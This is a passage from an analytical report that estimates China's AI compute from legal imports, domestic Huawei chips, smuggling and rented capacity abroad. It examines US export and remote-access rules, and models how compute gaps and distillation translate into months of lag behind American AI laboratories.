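|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
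| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimate of legal imports is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Nearly half of it comes from the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. This conversion is based on arithmetic speed, not memory, so it undervalues the H20, which may run trained models better than an H100.

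ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough range is 2.2 to 4.0 million.

The table has no separate line for chips made abroad through intermediaries, although many have come this way. Lennart Heim's RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Huawei, which ordered them through a proxy company. Heim estimates that they have the computing power of about 1 million H100s. These dies are already in the table, because Huawei builds them into its Ascend chips. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, with two. That makes 1.9 million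 dies, fewer than TSMC supplied. Adding Heim's million to the total would therefore count the same dies twice, and the 904,000 in the table is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make.

### What Chinese factories can make

The usual calculation for domestic production multiplies four numbers:

yearly output = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × performance per die

A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints the dies, and the yield is the share of them that work.

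| Step | Value | Result for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for Ascend chips | 20,000 a month | 240,000 wafers |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 19.2 million dies |
| Yield | 40% | 7.7 million working dies |
| Performance per die | 0.38 of an H100 | 2.9 million H100-equivalents |

The wafer figure is the maximum needed for Ascend production in the baseline of SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. SemiAnalysis puts the total advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The performance figure follows from ChinaTalk's rating of the 910C. The other two values are illustrative assumptions. The figure of 80 dies per wafer assumes that each die measures about 665 square millimetres, and the yield is a guess.

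The result is more than all the computing power ChinaTalk finds inside China. Yet The Substrate, a newsletter that published a forecast for 2026 early in the year, expected Huawei to add only about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The main reason is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A 910C needs two dies and eight stacks, so the number of finished chips is the smaller of

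working dies / 2 and HBM stacks / 8

The dies in the table would be enough for 3.8 million chips. The Substrate's figure corresponds to about 260,000 chips, which need 2.1 million HBM stacks. When memory limits production, doubling the yield adds no chips, while another million stacks add 125,000 chips, or about 96,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese firms stockpiled HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, as RAND notes, but these stockpiles will run out. The Substrate expected domestic output to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT produces more HBM.

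Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, may provide less computing power per gigabyte of memory. Tom's Hardware reports that it performs 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100, and has 144 gigabytes of memory. The 910C is equivalent to about three quarters of an H100 and has 128 gigabytes. The same amount of memory would therefore yield about 40% fewer H100-equivalents in the new chip. The 950DT uses a different type of memory, HiZQ 2.0, so the limit depends on how much of it Huawei can obtain.

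### Smuggled chips

Smuggling estimates extrapolate from known cases to unknown ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two such estimates, one from the exporting side and one from the market inside China.

On the exporting side, indictments and press reports describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres appeared to hold. Epoch AI discounts the total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light, using a median of 25% and an eightfold range, from 10%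 to 80%. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The market-side method multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. For 2024, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,565 chips each. Epoch AI thinks 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total is about 144,000 chips, near its final estimate of 169,000 for that year. Over both years, the market-side method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents. Blending the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

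ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is well within that range, but a single news story can change it substantially. The Supermicro indictment led ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. For 2024, it used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and counted each chip as an H100. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100-equivalents, because about a third of the chips were older A100s.

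### Rented chips

Chinese firms could legally rent chips abroad until November 2026, but providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese firms. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates an upper and a lower bound. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, of which 16 million remain after subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services. Excluding chips used by American AI laboratories leaves about 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million for rent, which is the upper bound. The lower bound of 670,000 is the total from deals reported by journalists, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it.

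Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents. It would take 27 such deals to reach ChinaTalk's estimate. But The Substrate forecast that a single project, ByteDance's biggest cluster with Oracle in Southeast Asia, would provide more than half of that estimate, reaching roughly 625,000 H100-equivalents by the summer of 2026.

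Chinese laboratories can probably use this capacity for large-scale training. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models in Southeast Asia. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. ChinaTalk doubts that large-scale training abroad is practical, because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign data centre. But the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, so if they are all in Malaysia, the distance to Beijing hardly affects the speed. A reader of the ChinaTalk article made a similar objection and suggested that China's rules on exporting user data are the bigger barrier.

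### The assumption that moves the total most

Rented capacity has the widest range in ChinaTalk's table, at 1.2 million, slightly wider than the range for smuggling. King's bounds on rented capacity are much further apart, and would put China's total at 2.5 million at the lower bound and 10.8 million at the upper. The upper bound unrealistically assumes that Chinese firms rent every available chip, but each additional tenth of that market would add 900,000 to the total, about twice ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling.

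ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second article with that title, tries to check the total by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. Running models would take the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working without pause. Actual chips are busy only 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them, plus another 128,000 for training. The article assumes that only 20% of all Chinese-controlled chips are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. Dividing the 558,000 needed by 20% gives a total equivalent to 2.8 million H100s.

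The match with the supply count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate depends on the assumed share in use. The estimate is 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, and any supply count in that range would have seemed to agree.

An official figure provides a better check on ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a Chinese government speech that put national AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, of which an H100 can do about 1 petaFLOPS, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate is 1.8 million, excluding the rented chips.

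### The forecasts for 2026 and what happened

Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity*, forecast China's total computing power without separating its sources. The forecast starts from 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 15% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers, compared with 75% for the United States. Ruiloba Portilla expected no significant growth by 2027 under the existing controls. If the United States kept tight limits on chip exports but loose ones on cloud access, China's capacity would grow by 65% a year to about 3.1 × 10²⁰. However, that figure includes only one year of growth, and two years would give 5.2 × 10²⁰.

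The starting figure is equivalent to only 190,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, a fraction of the other estimates, because it counts only chips in supercomputers. The study gives no range, and its single growth rate can't show the effect of closing one channel. Even so, its cloud scenario described American policy fairly well for most of 2026.

The Substrate made a separate forecast for each channel. In total, it forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Counting each B300 as 2.5 H100s gives 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. About 60% of this computing power would come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei chips, and the rest from chips that were smuggled or made abroad through intermediaries. The forecast excluded rented chips.

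The largest part of that forecast depended on decisions by two governments. In January 2026, the United States began to consider H200 sales to China case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Time cites a CNAS finding that the permitted exports were more than twice the number of chips Chinese manufacturers would make that year.

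Beijing then held the chips up. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, after selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Those sales can't account for the whole stockpile, since that would put the price at only $4,000 per chip, so Nvidia must have sold most of the chips earlier or not yet booked the sale.

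An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so The Substrate's 60% amounts to 480,000 chips. If between 50,000 and 200,000 H200s arrived and the other channels went as forecast, China acquired 370,000 to 520,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, near the bottom of the forecast range. Beijing could more than double that total by releasing the Hong Kong stockpile. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500. Even at a tenth of an H100 each, these would add 300,000 H100-equivalents when they arrive.

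### The new rule on renting

On 19 November 2026 the United States also restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide companies with headquarters or parent companies in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of chip speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with 50,000 H100s, so the new threshold is about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

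A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small for frontier training. At the speed per chip used in the previous section, it would need about 65 years to train a model the size of Grok 4, but it could repeat DeepSeek V3's final run of 2.8 million chip-hours in five months. Spreading the work over many sites doesn't avoid the threshold, because linked data centres count as one. Separate small sites could still run finished models. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

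The rented capacity didn't disappear immediately, because existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule may also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency behind the rule had previously advised that its regulations don't cover the service of providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress to extend its powers. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia separately requires data centres to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies.

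There are early signs of an effect. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region have spare capacity. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rules to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no overall loss, since other buyers are waiting for the chips. If Nvidia is right, the rules move chips from data centres that serve China to other customers, many of them American, and so widen the gap by leaving China with less computing power and the United States with more.

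The rule also requires overseas data centres to identify their end users, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Forecasters could eventually use that information to replace the least reliable number in these estimates with an actual count.

A rough projection shows how much depends on this channel. It assumes that the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grows 2.6-fold during 2026, to 52 million, and that the stock inside China grows from 1.8 million to about 2.25 million. The last column divides the rest of the world's stock by China's. This slightly exaggerates the American lead because it counts all non-Chinese stock as American.

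| Chinese rented capacity at the end of 2026 | China's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 million | 22 |
| Unchanged at 1.0 million | 3.3 million | 15 |
| Grows with the world stock to 2.7 million | 4.9 million | 10 |

### Why compute ratios run from about 5 to about 16

The same evidence supports very different ratios of US to Chinese computing power, even for a single date. If the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 all belong to either China or the United States, ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million for China gives a ratio of 6. Assigning the chips that China rents to the United States, where many of their owners are based, raises it to 10. An analyst who also missed the smuggled chips would get 14. Counting only the chips inside China, including smuggled ones, and using the low end of ChinaTalk's ranges gives 16.

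Other published figures measure different things. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* compares shares of world compute. Fist and colleagues separate what each country's chip industry produces from what its developers can use. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that compares one American laboratory with the whole Chinese industry.

| What the ratio counts | United States to China | Source |
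|---|---|---|
| National share of world compute | 5 | AI Futures Project |
| AI supercomputers | 5 | Ruiloba Portilla |
| National stock, with rented chips assigned to China | 6 | calculated from ChinaTalk |
| Total national capacity | 6 in the chart, "roughly 10" in the text | RAND |
| Compute that developers can access | 10 | Fist and colleagues |
| Chips each country owns, 2026 | over 20 | King |
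| Chip production | 50 to 100 | Fist and colleagues |
| Laboratory spending: Anthropic against MiniMax and Z.ai together | over 10 | Epoch AI |
| Laboratory compute: Google against DeepSeek | 15 | AI Futures Project |
| OpenAI against all of China's AI industry | about 1 | Understanding AI |
| Training runs: Grok 4 against DeepSeek V3 | about 150 | calculated from chip-hours |

The last row overstates the usual gap between training runs because it compares models released seven months apart, one of which used unusually little computing power. The gap also depends on how much each country concentrates its chips.

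Fist and colleagues explain that a production advantage of 50 to 100 times shrinks to an access advantage of 10 times because of permitted sales, smuggling, chips that TSMC and Samsung make for possible Chinese front companies, and cloud rental. These are the most informative two numbers in the table, because the difference between them is what export policy can change. The choice of ratio also affects forecasts: at the growth rates used in the first section, using 16 instead of 5 adds about five months to the lag.

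Chip ownership is often the wrong measure of how much compute a laboratory can use, in both the US and China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's total for China. But Google rents out part of that capacity, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all the compute they use. If an estimate counts the chips Anthropic rents from Google as part of Anthropic's compute, it should also count the chips ByteDance rents from Oracle as part of ByteDance's.

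### Power and money

Electricity doesn't currently limit China's computing power. University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) puts the country's generating capacity at about 3,400 gigawatts, two and a half times America's. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would draw 5 gigawatts, about 0.15% of that capacity, if each used 2.8 kilowatts, as at Alibaba's Zhangbei site. In 2025 alone China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, according to Fist and colleagues. Wind and solar plants produce their full output only part of the time, but China still has far more power than these chips would need.

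The United States may run short of power before China does. University of Washington cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the country will be 47 gigawatts short by 2028, even with the gas turbines that data centres install for themselves. xAI's Colossus 2 uses 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 47 gigawatts would run 47 million H100-equivalents, nearly the whole world stock in the projection above. Newer chips do more work per watt, which reduces the problem. But a new transmission line takes about ten years to plan and build, so spending more money won't necessarily prevent a shortage in 2028. If the shortage happens, some American chips will sit idle, and the ratio of American to Chinese usable compute will be lower than the ratio of chips owned.

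The gap between the US and China is larger in AI infrastructure spending than in stocks of chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware later put the four companies' plans at about $725 billion, an average of $181 billion each, which is about ten times Alibaba's planned yearly spending.

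In written testimony to a House committee, Chan argues that export controls and limited capital together hold back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. Large companies are limited more by the supply of chips than by capital. Their order for weaker Nvidia cards had a list price above $35 billion, so they can find money when a seller can deliver. But scarcity also makes each dollar buy less compute. By October 2026, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to about $900,000, according to CNA. At that price, Alibaba's entire yearly budget would buy about 157,000 H200s, down from 470,000 at the previous year's price. A model that treats chips and capital as independent inputs does not capture this effect.

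### Do export controls hold China back or push it forward?

Heim argues in RAND that the controls are worthwhile even if they don't stop any particular Chinese model. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with a tenth of the chips can still gather enough to train a flagship model. But it can support fewer frontier companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that ten times the compute allows an economy to employ ten times as many.

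Heim also expected the controls to affect individual models more as training clusters grow, since matching 100,000 B200s could take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and the extra chips use more power and are harder to connect. He predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025, but they did not on Epoch AI's index. That result weakens the claim that controls hardly affect individual models, but supports his argument that they slow China down.

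Anthropic goes further and calls the controls highly successful. It says China has stayed close to the United States in AI through talent, loopholes in the controls and the distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and would gain from tighter rules.

The opposing view is that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as the controls tightened, and that these chips are starting to be used to train models as well as run them. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that SMIC might double its wafer capacity and that Huawei might use advanced packaging to make up for older manufacturing technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly warned that keeping American firms out of China could benefit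 their Chinese competitors.

The production figures support Heim's view for the next year or two. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Guaranteed customers give Huawei a reason to expand, but a shortage of memory, not demand, limited its output, and Washington restricts memory sales too. Doubling SMIC's wafer output would add few chips without more memory stacks to go with them. The tripling of H200 prices also suggests that Chinese chips have not filled the gap.

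The self-sufficiency argument is stronger for software and over the longer run. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its code from Nvidia's CUDA platform to Huawei's CANN, and a laboratory that has switched has less reason to return if the controls end. But selling chips to China doesn't reliably prevent the shift. Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing kept most of the chips out and urged firms to use domestic processors. The controls may have led Beijing to distrust American supply, in which case they will continue to encourage self-sufficiency after they end.

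This dispute has little effect on forecasts to 2027, because new memory plants and chip factories take years to build. But forecasting to 2030 requires assuming a growth rate for Chinese production, and therefore how much the controls have raised that rate.

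## Turning a compute gap into a lag in months

Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than China's supply of chips would suggest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to explain why. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. In IFP's calculation, distillation, in which Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, closes about 6.5 months of that gap. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven that Epoch AI measured from test scores.

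The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because several other combinations of compute ratio, pace of progress and benefit from distillation also give a lag of about seven months.

### What the 16 counts

ChinaTalk, the source of all the IFP figures above, gives 16 as the ratio of all the compute that laboratories can use, including what Chinese laboratories rent abroad, not just the compute in training runs. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* uses the same number for the two countries' computing power, which is a different quantity because laboratories use only part of a country's chips. ChinaTalk's version suits the calculation better because laboratories train the models.

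A ratio of total compute gives the right lag only if both sides put the same share of their compute into training their best models. The shares may differ, since in Denain and Wu's figures, cited earlier, final training runs took a larger share of research spending at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI. A 16-fold gap in total compute would be a 12.5-fold gap in training compute if all Chinese laboratories divided their compute as Z.ai does, and a 6.8-fold gap if they divided it as MiniMax does.

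### Checking the 13 months

The formula from the first section gives the lag in years as ln R / ln G, where R is the compute ratio and G is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. If R is 16, a lag of 13 months requires a G of about 13. G would have that value if training compute grew by 5× a year and methods improved by 2.6×, or if total compute capacity grew by 2.6× and methods improved by 5×. Both combinations are within the range of the estimates in earlier sections, so a 13-month lag is plausible.

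The next table varies G. Its months come from the formula, not from IFP.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (G) | Lag at R = 16 | Lag if the follower is 4× as efficient | Months recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 4 | 4 |

A fourfold gain in efficiency halves the lag in every row because it reduces the compute ratio from 16 to 4, and the logarithm of 4 is half the logarithm of 16. 80,000 Hours can therefore describe distillation both as closing half the gap and as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

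The two descriptions give different lags when the compute ratio changes. Suppose tighter export controls raised the ratio to 100. At a G of 13, the lag from compute alone would be 21.5 months. If distillation still closed half of it, the lag would be 11 months, but distillation would have to provide a tenfold gain in efficiency. If distillation were still worth a factor of four, the lag would be 15 months. A forecaster should keep the factor of four, since distillation doesn't become more powerful when the follower loses chips. The experiments below suggest it may become less powerful.

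R and G affect the lag about equally over their plausible ranges. With G at 13, raising R from 5 to 20 lengthens the lag from 7.5 months to 14. With R at 16, raising G from 5 to 30 shortens it from 21 months to 10. Analysts may be able to narrow the range for R by counting chips. G is harder to estimate because it includes the yearly gain from better methods, which is poorly known.

### IFP's earlier figures

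In IFP's August report, Fist and colleagues put the compute ratio at about 10 and the current lead at about 8 months, and estimate that countering distillation could add about 7 more. Without distillation, the lead would be about 15 months at a ratio of 10, compared with 13 months at a ratio of 16 in ChinaTalk's account. A smaller compute advantage can produce a longer lead only if the frontier is moving more slowly. In the formula, the August figures imply a G of about 6, less than half the value implied by ChinaTalk's.

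They also fit poorly with IFP's estimate, in the same report, that training compute efficiency may be rising by at least 10× a year, a figure that includes better data and better use of finished models. With compute growing 5× a year, G would be at least 50, and a ratio of 10 would give a lag of at most 7 months. That is slightly less than the observed 8, so distillation would not be needed to explain why the lag is so short.

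The evidence behind the August figures is thin. The compute ratio comes from forthcoming work, and the seven months come from an unnamed estimate by the American AI industry, which wants the government to act against distillation. ChinaTalk notes that others have reached similar results, but these aren't all independent. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan also co-wrote IFP's report.

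### How much is there to explain?

The formula can also run backwards. If Chinese models trail by seven months, the leader's effective compute has grown by G^(7/12) over that time, so the follower behaves as if it had 1 / G^(7/12) of the leader's compute. At a G of 13, that is a little under a quarter. Its actual share is 1 / R, so the efficiency gain it must have found somewhere is

b = R / G^(7/12)

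| G | R = 6 | R = 10 | R = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3× | 3.9× | 6.3× |
| 13 | 1.3× | 2.2× | 3.6× |
| 30 | 0.8× | 1.4× | 2.2× |

The ratio of 6 comes from ChinaTalk's count of national stocks in the previous section, and the ratio of 10 comes from Fist and colleagues. In the bottom left cell the gain is below 1, so Chinese laboratories would be using their compute slightly less efficiently than American ones. In the top right cell they would need a sixfold advantage from distillation or something else. The observed lag alone therefore can't show that distillation matters.

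According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated its 6.5-month estimate against separate evidence, such as the results of DeepSeek's distillation experiments. The estimate is therefore more than a residual, although ChinaTalk describes the evidence as scarce.

The measured lag is uncertain too. ChinaTalk adds two months to it because American laboratories tend to hold finished models back longer than Chinese ones. If the true lag is nine months and compute alone implies 13, distillation recovers only four months, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2.3×. But ChinaTalk suspects that following the Americans is worth more than 6.5 months. Compute alone would then have to imply a lag of more than 15.5 months, which at a ratio of 16 requires a G of less than 9.

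### Three ways to do without chips

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers how a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute could try to compensate by inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods or training on the outputs of their models. It asks whether each option helps that laboratory more than it helps its rivals. This is the right test because R doesn't change when both sides gain equally. For example, if a new training method halves the compute that everyone needs, the gap in compute is still tenfold.

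Epoch AI thinks the laboratories with the most compute probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. Researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and these laboratories can also pay the best researchers. But scarcity could help a laboratory with less compute by giving it a reason to try risky ideas that save compute. A laboratory planning a very large training run has more to lose from an untested method and may prefer a familiar one. DeepSeek developed its efficient attention mechanism, MLA, and its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, while short of chips.

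Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 about ten times as much, although it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Developers who know that a method works can avoid repeating the failed attempts that led to it.

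Still, copying can't explain why the lag is seven months and not 13. The formula gives both sides equally good methods, so the 13 months already include instant and complete copying. A delay makes the lag longer. If the follower uses methods that are d years old, and methods improve by a factor of M each year, its effective compute falls by a further factor of M^d and the lag becomes

τ = (ln R + d × ln M) / ln G

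With R at 16, G at 13 and M at 2.6, a three-month delay adds about one month to the lag. In Epoch AI's example, a new training run takes roughly three months even when the follower knows the method from the first day. A seven-month delay, as with AlphaFold 2, adds 2.6 months, and a one-year delay adds 4.5 months.

This complicates ChinaTalk's calculation. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cyclists riding close behind others to save effort, to "distillation", and it includes using methods that American laboratories have already proved. If IFP's 13 months assume equal methods, as the formula does, adding the benefit of copied methods to the 6.5 months would count that benefit twice. On that assumption, China would also be more than 13 months behind if it were fully cut off from American methods.

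Only the third way, training on a rival's outputs, clearly passes Epoch AI's test, because a laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. It can train on the outputs of its own models, but so can other laboratories.

### What the distillation experiments found

In the best-documented experiment, DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, made by Alibaba, on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (a competition for strong school mathematicians), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

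| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student has about a twenty-fifth of the teacher's active parameters, the ones a model uses for each word it processes. It keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, but only 36% on AIME. The loss on GPQA is also severe, and the score understates it because guessing among the four options would score 25%.

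Epoch AI also compared how much pre-training compute distilled and ordinary models need to reach the same score. Ordinary models needed several times as much as distilled ones on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. At a G of 13, a factor of 100 equals 21.5 months of lag, more than the whole lag that IFP attributes to compute. A distilled Chinese model could therefore match the frontier on a test like MATH and still be many months behind in general. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher model. If distillation raised some of Kimi K3's skills much more than others, that could help explain why it lags by about one month on one index and five on the other.

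Evidence from broader sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so Epoch AI treats 6× as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Voters chose OpenAI's full GPT-5 over GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters. However, OpenAI's small models do much worse on tests of factual recall.

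Epoch AI's tentative guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. At a G of 13, a factor of 3 corresponds to about 5 months, a factor of 6 to about 8 months and a factor of 10 to about 11 months. IFP's factor of 4 is in the lower part of that range.

All of this evidence is weaker when applied to China. DeepSeek distilled its own model with full access to its reasoning, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, whereas a laboratory that copies a competitor's closed model gets less information from each answer. The experiments also used small student models, while the models that compete at the frontier are very large. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. That gain can't be converted into months without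 knowing how much ordinary training would have produced the same improvement.

Fist and colleagues argue that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to its American teacher, the less it can learn from it, and the R1 results are consistent with this. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A country that loses compute has to train smaller models, so it would fall behind both because it has less compute and because its models would learn less from their teachers. The factor of four could therefore shrink as R grows.

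### Data and practice environments

The formula has no separate term for data because its compute and methods terms already include it. Still, two laboratories with the same chips and published methods can have very different data, and distillation is one way for the laboratory with worse data to compensate.

This matters more now that American laboratories train so much by reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives a model a task with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem or software that must pass tests. The model tries many times and learns from the attempts that work. If it succeeds once in 50 tries, it learns relatively little from the other 49. With a worked solution from a stronger model, it has a successful example from the start.

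According to Hindustan Times, American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. This share roughly limits how much compute a laboratory can save by copying. A laboratory that skipped all the reinforcement learning but did everything else itself would need half of the leader's compute if the share is 50%, and a quarter if it is 75%. In early 2024, it would have saved only 5%. A fourfold reduction therefore requires either that reinforcement learning takes up three quarters of the leader's compute or that distillation also saves compute elsewhere, for example by replacing experiments. Distillation probably contributed little to Chinese progress in this way before 2024, but could contribute more as the share grows.

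A Chinese laboratory can't realistically skip all of it, however. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, points out that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well in a range of settings. The laboratory still has to build or buy environments, which are the simulated workplaces and problem sets where a model practises.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count bought environments among the capabilities that China derives from the United States, along with smuggled chips and distillation. ChinaTalk explains how a follower benefits. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, which the sellers often offer more widely and much more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk imagines two identical laboratories, one of which waits a few months and pays a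 tenth of the price.

Paying less for data and environments probably saves a laboratory little time. Suppose it spends 10% of its budget on them and 90% on compute. If their price falls to a tenth, the laboratory can move 9% of its budget to compute, which then grows by a tenth. At a G of 13, that is worth about two weeks. If data and environments took 30% of the budget, the same discount would be worth a month and a half. Even with cheap environments, the laboratory still has to pay for the compute a model uses to practise in them, whereas distillation replaces some of that compute.

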